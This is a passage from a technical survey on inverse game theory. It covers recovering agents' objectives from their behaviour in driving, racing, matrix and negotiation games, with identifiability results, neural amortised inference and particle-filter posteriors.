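Mᵢθᵢ = 0,

where θᵢ lists the agent's unknown weights and the matrix Mᵢ depends only on the dynamics and the gains. The solutions form the *null space* of Mᵢ, the set of all vectors that the matrix sends to zero. If θᵢ is a solution, so is any multiple of it, which is the scale ambiguity again. The best possible outcome is therefore a null space with one dimension. Günther and colleagues get this if the rank of the matrix, the number of independent equations in it, is one less than the number of unknowns. The weights then follow up to a single common factor. For this to happen, each agent must be able to push every component of the state independently. A driver with one steering wheel cannot do that, because lane position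 and heading both have to change through the same wheel.

Günther and colleagues study games with a fixed end, where the gains change as the end approaches, so every time step can add equations. In a game with no end, the gains are constant, which limits the number of equations. Kumar and Reddy (2026) show in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* that, with n state variables and mᵢ controls, agent i's constant gains give at most n × mᵢ equations. This is always fewer than the number of unknowns if every entry in the cost matrices is free. More data would not help, because the count already assumes that the observer knows the strategies perfectly.

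Physical constraints can widen the set of costs that fit the observed behaviour. Kumar and Reddy consider a driver and an automatic lane-keeping system that both apply torque to the same steering column. The sum of the torques immediately determines the steering angle, so only the lane error and the heading error have dynamics of their own. Each player's cost contains eight unknown numbers, but the behaviour gives only two equations, so the set of costs that fit has at least six dimensions.

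They simulated the pair with known weights and then recovered weights from the resulting behaviour, allowing no cross terms between state variables:

| Player | Lane error | Heading error | Steering angle | Own torque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, true | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| Driver, recovered | 0.31 | 0.80 | −0.99 | 0.97 |
| Automation, true | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Automation, recovered | 0.15 | −1.36 | 0.80 | 0.007 |

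Each cost also includes a weight on the other player's torque. The recovered weights reproduce the steering exactly, but they are not a rescaled version of the true ones. Taken literally, they reward the driver for large steering angles and the automatic system for pointing the car the wrong way. Ruling out cross terms reduced the set of solutions, but not enough to determine the true weights.

When Kumar and Reddy allowed cross terms, they found another pair of cost functions that fit the observed behaviour, and the game with those costs has two equilibria. In one, the driver and the automation steer as observed, and in the other they steer differently. Cost functions can therefore fit everything an observer has seen without determining what the players will do in the same game.

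The set of solutions is convex and splits into a separate set for each player. Any average of two solutions is therefore also a solution, and a standard convex program can check whether a solution exists.

### One agent that keeps replanning

A deadline can help an observer infer the objective even when there is only one agent. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) considers an agent that controls a linear system for a limited number of steps. Its cost has quadratic and linear terms in the state. If the cost of control is known and the agent starts from states in every direction, its behaviour identifies both terms. The known control cost fixes the scale, and the agent's feedback gains, which change as the deadline approaches, supply the remaining equations.

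A receding-horizon planner never gets near its deadline, so the observer sees the beginning of many plans and the end of none. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* works out what this costs. The first action is always

u = Mx + b,

where x is the state, M is a fixed matrix of gains and b is a fixed offset. With n state variables and m controls, M and b together contain m(n + 1) numbers. These numbers are all that anyone can ever learn from watching, so a cost function with more free parameters than that is not identifiable from any quantity of data.

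An agent's linear costs cannot be fully recovered from its behaviour, even when its quadratic costs are known. There are two linear terms. The first, q, is a cost on the state, which might make a car prefer to be further along the road. The second, r, is a cost on the action, which might make it prefer to accelerate. Each changes the action by the same amount in every state, so the observer sees only their combined effect, in the offset b. With n state variables and m controls, b has m components, while q and r together have n + m. At least n directions in the space of linear costs therefore have no effect on behaviour. One exact observation reveals b, and further observations add no information. Even if r is known in advance, q has n components and cannot be identified when there are more state variables than controls. This is the case for a simple model of a car, which has four state variables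 (two for position, one for heading and one for speed) and two controls.

If the quadratic costs are unknown too, observing a new state adds information only if that state lies outside the *affine hull* of the states already seen. For two states, the affine hull is the straight line through them, and for three it is usually a plane. With two state variables, such as position and speed, observations at three states that do not lie on one line contain all the available information, and further observations can only average out noise. The proofs cover one agent with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

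### Actions that players rarely take

Matrix games have no dynamics, but they raise a problem that does not appear in the linear-quadratic results. Suppose a player chooses between actions A and B, and an observer assumes a Nash equilibrium. If the player always picks B, the observer can conclude only that A is no better than B. If the player picks A even one time in a thousand, A and B must be exactly equally good, since otherwise the player would drop the worse one. An observer who has seen only B cannot tell whether the player never picks A or picks it very rarely, yet the two cases have very different *feasible sets*, the sets of all payoffs consistent with the behaviour.

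Barbara and colleagues use this jump to prove that, in the worst case, no number of observations is enough to estimate the feasible set of an exact equilibrium. They then look for conditions that make the problem solvable. Let n be the number of actions, ε the allowed error in the set and δ the allowed probability of failure. If players use each of their actions with a probability of at least π, or not at all, the number of observations needed grows roughly as

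log(1/δ)/π + (n + log(1/δ))/ε².

The first part is the time it takes to see every action that a player uses. An action with a probability of 1% has about a 5% chance of staying unseen for 300 rounds, so an observer who accepts that risk needs about 300 rounds for this part alone. The second part is the time it takes to measure how often the players choose each action.

The jump disappears if the players are only approximately in equilibrium, so that each could gain up to α by switching. This tolerance absorbs the effect of rare actions, so the observer no longer needs a minimum probability. However, the number of observations grows as (n + log(1/δ))/(ε²α), which becomes very large as the players approach exact equilibrium. No method can improve on these rates, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. A simple method achieves them, provided that ε is small in the approximate case. It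 counts how often each player chose each action, treats those frequencies as the equilibrium and returns every payoff table consistent with it.

### Agents that make mistakes

Noisy behaviour can be more informative than perfect play. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player chooses better actions more often but does not always choose the best one. In the usual form, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where the payoff is averaged over the other players' behaviour and τ is the *temperature*. As τ rises from near zero to very high values, a player goes from almost always picking the best action to picking almost at random.

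The logarithm of the ratio of two actions' probabilities then gives the difference between their payoffs. If a player chooses left 73% of the time and right 27%, the logarithm is about 1, so left is better than right by one unit when τ = 1. The observer learns how much better one action is than the other, whereas an exact equilibrium would show only that it is at least as good. Every action also has positive probability, so there is no jump between rare actions and unused ones.

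*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a test for zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It assumes that the temperature is known and that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. If player 1 has m actions and player 2 has n, there are (m − 1) + (n − 1) linear equations in the d weights, and the weights are identifiable if and only if d of these equations are independent. With ten actions each, there are 18 equations, while an unrestricted payoff table has 100 entries. Identification therefore relies heavily on the features, and an observer who picks the wrong ones will get precise but wrong estimates. When the condition holds, the error in the estimated payoffs halves each time the number of observations quadruples.

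When the condition fails, Liao and colleagues estimate a set of weights instead. They keep all weights that satisfy the equations to within a threshold that shrinks as data accumulate, and they rule out very large weights. With high probability, this set contains every feasible weight vector. It converges to the true feasible set at the same rate, but does not shrink to a single point even with unlimited data.

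All of this assumes that the temperature is known. Multiplying the payoffs and the temperature by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so a player who chooses left 73% of the time may have a temperature of 1 and a payoff difference of 1, or a temperature of 2 and a payoff difference of 2. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the problem as being unable to tell a careful player in a low-stakes game from an erratic player in a high-stakes one.

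Virk and colleagues solve this by assuming that the weight vector has a known length, say 1. Least squares gives the ratio of the weights to the temperature, and the assumed length then separates the two. They prove that this recovers both the weights and the temperature if and only if the equations have full rank and the players do not choose all their actions equally often. Uniform play would mean that the features make no difference, which contradicts a weight vector of length 1.

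They tested the method on random games with ten actions per player, a true temperature of 2 and 10,000 observations:

| Method | Temperature assumed | Error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Virk and colleagues | None (estimated) | 0.12 |
| Known-temperature method | 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
| Known-temperature method | 1 | 0.50 |
| Known-temperature method | 4 | 1.04 |

The large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Assuming half the true temperature halves the weights, and halving a vector of length 1 gives an error of 0.5. Doubling the vector gives an error of 1. The good result in the first row depends on the assumed length, which behaviour cannot confirm. When Virk and colleagues gave their method lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length, but the direction of the weight vector stayed accurate. The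 observer can learn from play only the relative importance of the features and how large the stakes are compared with the noise.

### The same agent in different company

In the two-agent example, the observer distinguished a distant goal from a wish for company by changing agent 1's goal. Changing the partner can also separate explanations like these. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study agents whose rewards have two parts, the agent's own *intrinsic* reward and the average intrinsic reward of its partners multiplied by an altruism level λ. This level is positive for an agent that wants to help, zero for a selfish one and negative for a spiteful one. Someone who carries onions to the pot may like carrying onions, or may want to help a partner who wants soup.

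Watching one group is not enough to determine the weights, even for an observer who knows every altruism level, because adding a bonus for entering a state and subtracting it on leaving changes no agent's behaviour. Reward-learning researchers call this *potential shaping*. To leave behaviour unchanged, the bonus has to match how the state tends to change after each action, which depends on what the partners do. If the observer sees the same agent with different partners, a bonus that is undetectable in one group will usually be detectable in the other.

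Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that an observer can recover every agent's altruism level exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, by observing each agent in two groups. The agent's partners in the two groups must affect the dynamics in sufficiently different ways (a rank condition). This requires only one more agent than the game has places, and in the best case three groups in total. The proof assumes that the agents play a quantal response equilibrium with a known temperature, know each other's intrinsic rewards and are equally altruistic towards everyone. The last assumption matters most for people, who often treat friends and strangers differently.

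In simulations, Villin and Dimitrakakis took the same total number of recordings from either one group of agents or several. In random three-player games with 512 states, their preferred method's error in estimating altruism fell from 0.35 with one group to 0.02 with four, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Since the amount of data was fixed, the improvement came from the variety of groups. A second method, which assumes exactly the kind of equilibrium that the simulated agents played, had an error of 0.06 with one group. Both methods start from prior beliefs, such as that rewards are probably close to zero. A correct model of behaviour and a reasonable prior can therefore make up for some of the missing variety, though the second method did poorly in four-player games.

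Confusing the two motives caused practical problems in a simulated kitchen where three mildly spiteful chefs worked in pairs. Villin and Dimitrakakis wanted to replace one chef in a pair with an artificial partner that would use the inferred rewards to help the other. With rewards inferred from all three pairs, the partner behaved almost as well as one that knew the true rewards. When an existing method learned from only one pair, raising the partner's intended altruism did not make it more helpful, and the partner sometimes did harm.

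### Choosing among the weights that remain

Some ambiguity remains when the observer cannot arrange more varied situations. The easiest part to remove is the scale of the weights. An observer can set one weight to 1, make the weights add up to 1, or fix the length of the weight vector, and the choice does not affect the agent's predicted behaviour. The one danger is setting a weight to 1 when its true value is zero. For example, the objective (x₂ − g₂)² + w₂(x₂ − x₁)² gives the agent's own goal a weight of 1, so no finite w₂ can represent an agent with no goal of its own.

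Resolving a trade-off between weights requires a substantive assumption, most commonly a prior. Among weights that explain the behaviour equally well, the prior favours some over others, and Bayesian methods keep the whole posterior instead of one estimate. But a prior does not add evidence. When the observer sees agent 2 stop at 2, all the points on the line g₂ = 2 + w₂ have the same likelihood, so their relative probabilities remain those of the prior, however many times the scene repeats.

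Rules that look neutral also build in assumptions. Liao and colleagues suggest choosing the shortest weight vector in the feasible set, which keeps the estimate stable. In the two-agent example, the shortest vector on the line is g₂ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the trivial cost function that makes agent 2 indifferent to where it stops. If the observer allows only non-negative weights, the rule gives g₂ = 2 and w₂ = 0, which amounts to assuming that agent 2 ignores agent 1.

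Another response is to report the whole feasible set. Barbara and colleagues argue for this because it lets the observer postpone choosing from the set until they know how the payoffs will be used. For instance, an observer who later learns that the game is symmetric can discard any asymmetric payoffs.

The feasible set also lets an observer measure how much the ambiguity matters. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) criticise the common practice of picking an arbitrary member of the set and treating it as the truth, because this gives no estimate of how bad the result could be. They define a loss for each intended use and recommend the choice whose worst loss over the set is smallest. They call that smallest worst loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for that use.

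Their framework is for single agents, but it carries over easily to the two agents on a line. Suppose the observer has seen agent 2 stop at 2 when g₁ = 0, knows that w₂ is between 0 and 2, and must predict where agent 2 will stop when g₁ = 6. The feasible weights give predictions from 2 to 5. An observer who picks (2, 0) could be wrong by 3, while one who predicts 3.5 can be wrong by at most 1.5, so the uninformativeness is 1.5. If the task is instead to predict agent 2 when g₁ is 0 again, the same feasible set has an uninformativeness of zero. When the uninformativeness is too large for the task, the observer has to find more data or accept a weaker guarantee. An ego agent that takes part in the game can also choose its actions to produce informative data.

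The last response is to look for weights that predict well instead of the true weights. The merging tests of Liu and colleagues suggest that such weights are often enough over short horizons. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* gives conditions under which they are always enough. All cost functions that reproduce a replanning agent's observed actions also agree on its action in every state within the affine hull of the observed states. Outside the hull, the error is at most the distance from the hull times the difference between the true and inferred gains. If only the linear costs are unknown, the predictions are exact everywhere, even though the costs themselves cannot be recovered.

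These guarantees assume that the agent keeps planning as before. The paper also tests what happens when the agent plans fewer steps ahead, using an agent with two state variables and one control. From eight observations of the agent planning ten steps ahead, the method inferred a quadratic cost on the state with three unknown numbers. The agent's behaviour depended on only two gains, so the data could not determine all three. The inferred cost was then used to predict the agent's actions in 1,000 new states with shorter planning horizons. With four steps, the average error was 0.16, compared with 0.70 for a regression that reused the observed gains. With two steps, the errors were 0.38 and 1.86 respectively. The inferred cost was better in both cases because it could be optimised again for the new horizon. The observations had no noise, so the remaining errors reflect the ambiguity in the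 cost.

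## Neural networks that read weights from interaction histories

Gradient descent has to search for θ again with every new window of observations, even after many similar windows. In the seven-car merge of Liu and colleagues, this search took most of the 0.68 seconds per time step, since a planner that only solved the forward game needed 0.031 seconds.

*Amortised inference* does the search for θ in advance by training a neural network on many recorded or simulated interactions until it can estimate θ from a window of past observations in a single pass.

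The two agents on a line show how such training can work. Suppose g₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so that agent 2 stops at x₂ = 2g₂/3. The smallest possible "network" has one adjustable number c and estimates agent 2's goal as c × x₂. If the training scenes come with *labels*, meaning the true goals, training adjusts c to minimise

(c x₂ − g₂)².

If nobody knows the goals, training can pass the estimate to a game solver, which predicts that agent 2 stops at 2c x₂/3. It then minimises the gap between this prediction and the observed position:

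(2c x₂/3 − x₂)².

Both losses reach zero at c = 1.5. An observer who sees agent 2 stop at 2 can then find the goal of 3 with one multiplication, 1.5 × 2, whereas gradient descent had to solve the game ten times to come within 0.01 of it. Training without labels also requires the solver's gradient, which is 2/3 here.

### Training on known goals

In *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning*, Qiu, Ouano and colleagues (2025) use labels to train a goal inference network. Their main aim is to make the game smaller, because the time needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of players. They train another network to select the few agents that matter to the ego agent, which typically shrinks the game by 50% to 75%. The planner also needs estimates of where those agents are going, which the goal inference network provides.

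The goal network reads the positions of all agents over ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and one version also reads their velocities. A recurrent unit, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, condenses each agent's path into 64 numbers. Further layers combine the summaries of all agents, so the estimate for one agent can depend on how the others moved, and output each agent's estimated goal as two coordinates.

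Qiu and colleagues simulate the training data by drawing random starting points and goals, solving the game, and recording the resulting trajectories. The goals behind each trajectory serve as its labels, and training reduces the distance between them and the network's output. All the simulated agents weigh speed, effort and distance from others in the same way, so only their goals are unknown.

Qiu and colleagues ran the same tests with the true goals and with the inferred ones, so their results show how much the errors in inference matter:

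| Agents | Measure | True goals | Inferred goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Average error of predicted path (m) | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 4 | Error at the end of the path (m) | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| 4 | Smallest distance to another agent when planning (m) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10 | Average error of predicted path (m) | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 10 | Error at the end of the path (m) | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 10 | Smallest distance to another agent when planning (m) | 0.50 | 0.49 |

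With ten agents, using the inferred goals nearly doubles the average prediction error, yet the ego agent keeps almost the same distance from the others. This is probably because avoiding a neighbour depends mostly on its current position, which the planner receives at every step. The network infers the goals only once, from the first second of motion, so an early mistake lasts for the whole run.

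Labels are easy to get from a simulator but hard to get from people. When Qiu and colleagues also tested their player selection on recordings of real pedestrians, they supplied the true goals. An observer can at least see a pedestrian's destination at the end of a recording, whereas the weight a driver puts on comfort relative to time isn't recorded.

### Training through the game solver

Without labels, the training signal has to come from the trajectories. The network reads a window and outputs θ, a differentiable solver computes the equilibrium for that θ, and the loss measures the distance between the equilibrium and observed trajectories. The gradient of the loss passes back through the solver to the network's internal parameters. Qiu and colleagues train the network that selects players in this way, since nobody can label which agents truly matter.

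This loss cannot identify θ when the behaviour does not. For example, if agent 2 stops at 2, the pairs (2, 0) and (3, 1) have the same loss, and the network's initial state and the details of training determine which one it returns. A network trained on labels would instead return a typical pair from its training set, so the choice of training scenes acts as a prior.

Geiger and Straehle (2020) present an early network of this kind in *Learning Game-Theoretic Models of Multiagent Trajectories Using Implicit Layers*. Their "preference revelation" network takes the past paths of the cars in a highway merge and outputs the drivers' preferences, such as their desired speeds. A game solver in the next layer turns these preferences into predicted paths.

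To keep the solver fast, Geiger and Straehle consider only *potential games*. In a potential game, there is a single function, the potential, with the following property: whenever one agent changes its plan and the others keep theirs, the change in that agent's cost equals the change in the potential. Any local minimum of the potential is then a local equilibrium, so the solver has one function to minimise instead of several linked problems. With w₂ = 1, the two-agent example is a potential game, and its potential is

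(x₁ − g₁)² + (x₂ − g₂)² + (x₁ − x₂)².

For g₁ = 0 and g₂ = 3, the minimum is at the equilibrium found earlier, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. If agent 1 wanted to be near agent 2 while agent 2 wanted to get away, no such function would exist. Geiger and Straehle's games combine one term that all drivers share, such as avoiding a crash, with terms for each driver's own speed and lane. This form suits ordinary traffic but can't represent a chase.

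A merge usually has more than one equilibrium, because either car can go first. Geiger and Straehle therefore divide the possible joint plans into regions, according to which car goes first and when the merge happens, so that each region contains only one equilibrium. Another network estimates how likely each region is, so the prediction can contain two distinct futures with a probability for each.

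Geiger and Straehle tested the method on drone recordings of real merges between two cars, with 25 scenes from an existing dataset and 23 from a new one. On the existing dataset, the average error over the next seven seconds was 3.6 metres, compared with 5.0 and 5.2 for two neural predictors without a game. On the new dataset, the game-based method had no advantage (3.7 metres against 3.6 and 3.7). A variant that assumed drivers would want to travel close to their recent speed did better on both, with errors of 2.9 and 3.2 metres. Part of the gain therefore came from prior knowledge about drivers, which the game made easy to add. Geiger and Straehle note that the small datasets limit the significance of the results.

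A game also lets the model make predictions for situations that never occurred in the data. Geiger and Straehle imagined that the car on the highway had a technical failure and needed to stop while the other car was merging, so they set the failing car's desired speed to zero and solved the game again. The solver returned two plans. Either the failing car stops completely and the other merges in front of it, or it keeps moving slowly and the other merges behind. No car in the recordings had braked to a stop. This was a single illustrative case, but it shows that a parameter with a known meaning can be changed to model a new situation.

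Liu and colleagues removed the restriction to potential games by using a solver that can differentiate the equilibria of more general games. In a small trial, they trained a two-layer network on the likelihood of the observations, without labels, to predict the other drivers' objectives from the ten most recent steps of partial observations. They used its output as the first guess for gradient descent, which cut the computing time in the seven-car merge by more than 60% with only a marginal loss in performance. This reduces the 0.68 seconds above to at most about 0.27 seconds, which is still too slow for a simulation that advances every 0.1 seconds.

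### Cost weights that change during a race

A driver's priorities can change within seconds, as when a gap opens beside a rival. Hu, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2024), in *Think Deep and Fast*, built a method called Neural NOD for simulated car racing, where the weights have to follow such changes. NOD stands for *nonlinear opinion dynamics*, a model of how agents form preferences between options. An agent's *opinion* of an option, such as overtaking, is a number that is positive if the agent favours it, negative if it does not, and zero if it is undecided. With one agent and one option, the opinion z changes at the rate

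−d z + b + λ tanh(α z).

The damping d pulls the opinion back towards zero, and the bias b pushes it one way. The last term reinforces the agent's current opinion by a bounded amount that depends on the gain α and the *attention* λ. Suppose d = α = 1 and the bias is only 0.01. If λ = 0.5, the opinion settles at 0.02 and the agent stays practically undecided. If λ = 2, zero is no longer a stable resting point, and the opinion grows until it reaches about 1.9. Raising the attention thus turns a slight preference into a firm decision. Hu and colleagues prove a general version of this result, with conditions on the gains and the attention under which the model cannot get stuck in indecision. The full model also links opinions across options and across agents.

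In Neural NOD, each opinion is a cost weight in the racing game. The ego car has weights on overtaking, following, and moving to the inside or outside of the track, and its rival has weights on blocking and the same two sideways moves. A network takes the current positions and speeds and sets the damping, biases, gains and attention that govern how the opinions evolve. A game solver plans with the resulting weights ten times a second. The network takes only the current state as input, but past states still affect the weights because each opinion evolves from its previous value. Hu and colleagues note that a network that takes a longer history as input could replace it.

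They trained the system without labels, by differentiating through a solver for feedback strategies and fitting whole batches of recorded races. One baseline was a network of the same size that also learned through an inverse game but output the cost weights directly. The other was *behaviour cloning*, in which a network learns to copy the recorded steering and acceleration without using a game model. Each method drove 100 races against each kind of rival. The published overtaking percentages match shares of the safe races, so the table converts them to numbers of races.

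| Test | Result out of 100 races | Neural NOD | Direct weights | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival as in training | Safe | 95 | 95 | 90 |
| | Safe and ahead at the end | 92 | 89 | 80 |
| More aggressive rival | Safe | 91 | 82 | 66 |
| | Safe and ahead at the end | 70 | 51 | 40 |
| Rival driven by behaviour cloning | Safe | 87 | 70 | 55 |
| | Safe and ahead at the end | 65 | 43 | 34 |
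| Training on human races | Safe | 81 | 78 | 62 |
| | Safe and ahead at the end | 67 | 42 | 47 |

Against familiar rivals, the difference between Neural NOD and direct weights is small and could be due to chance. It becomes large when the rival blocks much harder than any rival in training. Both methods include a game, and both are much safer than behaviour cloning. In most of these tests the rival planned with the same kind of game, which gave the two methods an advantage, but they kept their lead when the rival was a cloned policy. The human races came from people in a driving simulator, whereas all the rivals in the tests were programs, so the results do not show how Neural NOD would race against a person.

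Over one full lap, with a new rival appearing after each successful pass, Neural NOD overtook nine cars without crashing and finished in 101.4 seconds. The network with direct weights overtook seven, crashed twice and took 114.2 seconds.

Unlike the weights in an ordinary inverse game, the weights in Neural NOD describe an agent's tactics at one moment. A rival that wants to block in one corner may not want to in the next. The weights are therefore useful for planning the next few seconds but reveal less about any lasting preference.

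### Models that never state an objective

A network can also model another agent without using a game. Papoudakis and Albrecht (2020), in *Variational Autoencoders for Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Systems*, train an encoder to compress another agent's behaviour into an *embedding*, a short list of numbers. A decoder must predict the agent's actions from its observations and the embedding, so the embedding has to capture how the agent behaves. The ego agent then learns a policy by reinforcement learning, with the embedding as an extra input. In one version, the encoder reads only the ego agent's own observations, actions and rewards, so the other agent's records are needed only during training. In most of their tasks, this version earned at least as much reward as methods that also had the other agent's records during play.

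One of their tests is a 25-round prisoner's dilemma in which the other player either always defects or repeats the ego agent's last move. The ego agent should defect against the first type of opponent and cooperate with the second, so it has to work out which one it faces. Neither type minimises a cost, and the embedding does not require opponents to. A game-based method would have to explain both rules as the pursuit of some objective.

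The drawback of this freedom is that the numbers in an embedding have no meaning outside the policy that learned to use them. A researcher cannot find the entry for desired speed and set it to zero, the way Geiger and Straehle did for the failing car. If the ego agent's task changes, its policy has to be retrained, whereas an inferred cost function can be used directly in a new game.

Petran and Edelkamp (2027), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, predict only the other agent's destination. Two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, and each sees only the cells around it. A transformer, a network that can relate any part of a sequence to any other, reads up to 50 past observations and outputs a heatmap of where the opponent is probably going. After each game, a program creates the training labels by marking the food that the opponent reached next as its goal for the preceding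 steps. The predicting agent's policy takes the heatmap as an extra input.

The heatmap helped most when food was scattered and vision was short. In that setting, the policy averaged 3.33 pieces of food per game, against about 2.7 for a similar policy without a heatmap. When Petran and Edelkamp blanked the heatmap during play, the score dropped to 2.23, though some of this drop may come from the blank input, which the policy had never seen in training. The heatmap barely helped against an opponent that went for the food nearest to the ego agent, because the ego agent already knew its own position. It also helped little on a map with plenty of food close together, where losing one piece makes little difference. These are averages over three training runs, and the variation between runs was sometimes as large as the gain.

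Language models can imitate another agent from a written record of its behaviour, without any new training. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, study repeated negotiations between a buyer with a secret budget and a seller with a secret production cost. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with access to the record of earlier rounds, but in most cases their results did not improve. The researchers then had another model read the record and play the part of the opponent. The negotiating model drafts several possible offers, simulates the rest of the conversation after each, and makes the offer with the best simulated result. This improved performance significantly over repeated rounds. The method simulates what the opponent would say without explicitly representing its objective, whereas an inverse game would estimate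 the budget or the cost.

Playing well does not show that a model has inferred anything about its opponent. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests this with a game of hide-and-seek in which each player picks one of two actions every round, and the seeker wins if the actions match while the hider wins if they differ. A player who puts the chance of an opponent's action at 51% should make the same move as one who puts it at 99%, so a player with a badly wrong forecast can still win. The opponents are algorithms, so the researchers know the exact probability of each move and what the opponent expects the model to do.

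Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to predict the opponent's next move. Its mean squared error was 0.012 when the prompt described the type of opponent and its settings, and 0.052 when the model had only the history. Leaving the description out of half the training examples cut the history-only error by about a third, compared with always including it. They also tested GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded. When it had to infer the opponent's expectations from the history, its answers were less accurate than always saying 50%. In a test of 54 decisions, it chose the best action 67% of the time using its own estimate of those expectations, and 96% of the time when the researchers supplied the true ones. GPT-5.4 could use information about its opponent but was poor at extracting it from the history, the task that amortised inference trains a network to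 perform.

### Where a single pass goes wrong

Every network has trouble with histories unlike its training data. The one-number network from the start of this section learned c = 1.5 from scenes in which agent 1's goal was 0. If both agents' goals are 3, agent 2 stops at 3, and the network estimates agent 2's goal as 4.5. Gradient descent would not make this mistake, because the solver takes agent 1's goal into account, while the network does not receive it as input. Liu, Niu and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier network for predicting cost weights without taking the road map as input.

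A larger network with more inputs makes such failures rarer, but the range of its training scenes still limits its accuracy. That range includes the number of agents. Qiu and colleagues trained separate networks for four and ten agents, and handled 20 by keeping only the ten nearest. The racing results show the same weakness, since the network with direct weights went from 89 wins to 51 when the rival became more aggressive. Part of that fall may only reflect a harder race, but Hu and colleagues did not include a planner that knew the rival's true weights, so the two effects cannot be separated.

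A network can also be inaccurate on familiar scenes. It uses one set of internal parameters for all its training examples, so its answer for any one of them is usually a little worse than a full optimisation would find. Researchers call this shortfall the *amortisation gap*. A few gradient steps can reduce it and can also correct errors on unfamiliar scenes. Starting from the wrong estimate of 4.5, with the step size of 0.5 used earlier, the next guesses are 3.83, 3.46 and 3.26. It therefore makes sense to use the network for the first guess, as Liu and colleagues did, although each correction again requires solving the game.

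Better optimisation doesn't help when the history is ambiguous. Suppose that 70% of the cars with a certain early history go straight at the intersection, to a point 20 metres ahead, and 30% turn left, to a point 20 metres to the side. If the network learns from labels with a squared-error loss, the best single prediction is the average, a point 14 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left, where no driver is going. Qiu and colleagues use the unsquared distance to the true goal as the loss, so the best prediction is the point straight ahead, which ignores the left turn. Training through a solver doesn't help if the loss covers only the observed window, because both destinations fit the window equally well. Geiger and Straehle's network can represent uncertainty about which car goes first, but it outputs only one set of preferences for each driver. To represent both destinations, a network has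 to output a distribution over θ, as Jain and colleagues' network does.

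## Keeping a distribution over the weights

A driver who has just reached the intersection may go straight or turn left, and only a posterior can keep both possibilities open. Bayes' rule gives it in one line:

p(θ | y) = p(y | θ) p(θ) / p(y).

The observer has to solve the forward game to compute the likelihood p(y | θ) for any one value of θ. If the driver had only two possible destinations, exact inference would be easy. The observer would solve two games, multiply each likelihood by its prior probability, and divide each product by their sum.

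Destinations and cost weights vary continuously, though, and *Auto-Encoding Bayesian Inverse Games* (Liu, Peters and colleagues, 2024) describes the problems that arise. First, the observer usually has no prior. It has to estimate how often drivers turn left at a given intersection, or how much they care about comfort, from recorded traffic, which shows their paths but not their objectives.

The denominator causes more trouble. It is the integral

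p(y) = ∫ p(y | θ) p(θ) dθ,

and every value of θ inside it requires a solved game. With two hidden numbers, a grid of 100 values for each means 10,000 games, which Fridovich-Keil's batch solver could finish in about 4 seconds for two cars. With two other drivers and two hidden numbers each, the grid has 100 million points. Even at the two-car speed, that takes 12 hours for a single update.

The posterior may also have several peaks, such as one for each destination, so no simple formula describes it. Liu and colleagues point out that a planner rarely needs the formula, because it can work with samples, meaning values of θ drawn in proportion to their posterior probability. Practical methods differ mainly in how they get the samples and how many games they have to solve to do so.

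### One game for every guess

A *particle filter* represents the posterior by a list of guesses, called particles, each with a share of the probability. For the two agents on a line, with g₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, agent 2 stops at 2g₂/3. The filter starts with three particles for agent 2's goal, g₂ = 2, 3 and 4, with equal shares. The observer measures agent 2's position as 1.9, using a sensor whose error has a standard deviation of 0.5. The filter multiplies each share by the Gaussian density of the gap between the predicted and measured positions, then rescales the shares to add up to one. The last column assumes that a second measurement also gives 1.9.

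| Particle's goal | Predicted position | Share after one measurement | Share after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 29% | 21% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 54% | 72% |
| 4 | 2.67 | 17% | 7% |

The particles can form any pattern, including two separate clusters, so the method can represent a distribution with several peaks. But the goal that fits best is 2.85, which is not on the list. A useful filter needs many particles, and the number grows quickly with the number of hidden parameters. After many observations, a few particles hold nearly all the probability. The usual remedy is to replace the improbable particles with slightly altered copies of the probable ones.

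When agents move, every particle needs a new game solution at every time step. Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020), in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games*, measured how much computation this takes in a related problem. Their robot knows everyone's objectives but must infer which of several equilibria the others are heading for. When three agents cross paths, they found eight kinds of equilibrium. The agents may all curve round each other clockwise or anticlockwise, or pass through the middle one at a time, in any of six orders.

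The robot starts the game solver from 50 random sets of strategies, because different starting points lead to different equilibria. Every 0.1 seconds, it solves each particle's game again from the previous solution, predicts the next positions, and updates the shares as in the table. It also merges particles that have reached the same equilibrium. The filter can never infer an equilibrium that none of the starting points leads to.

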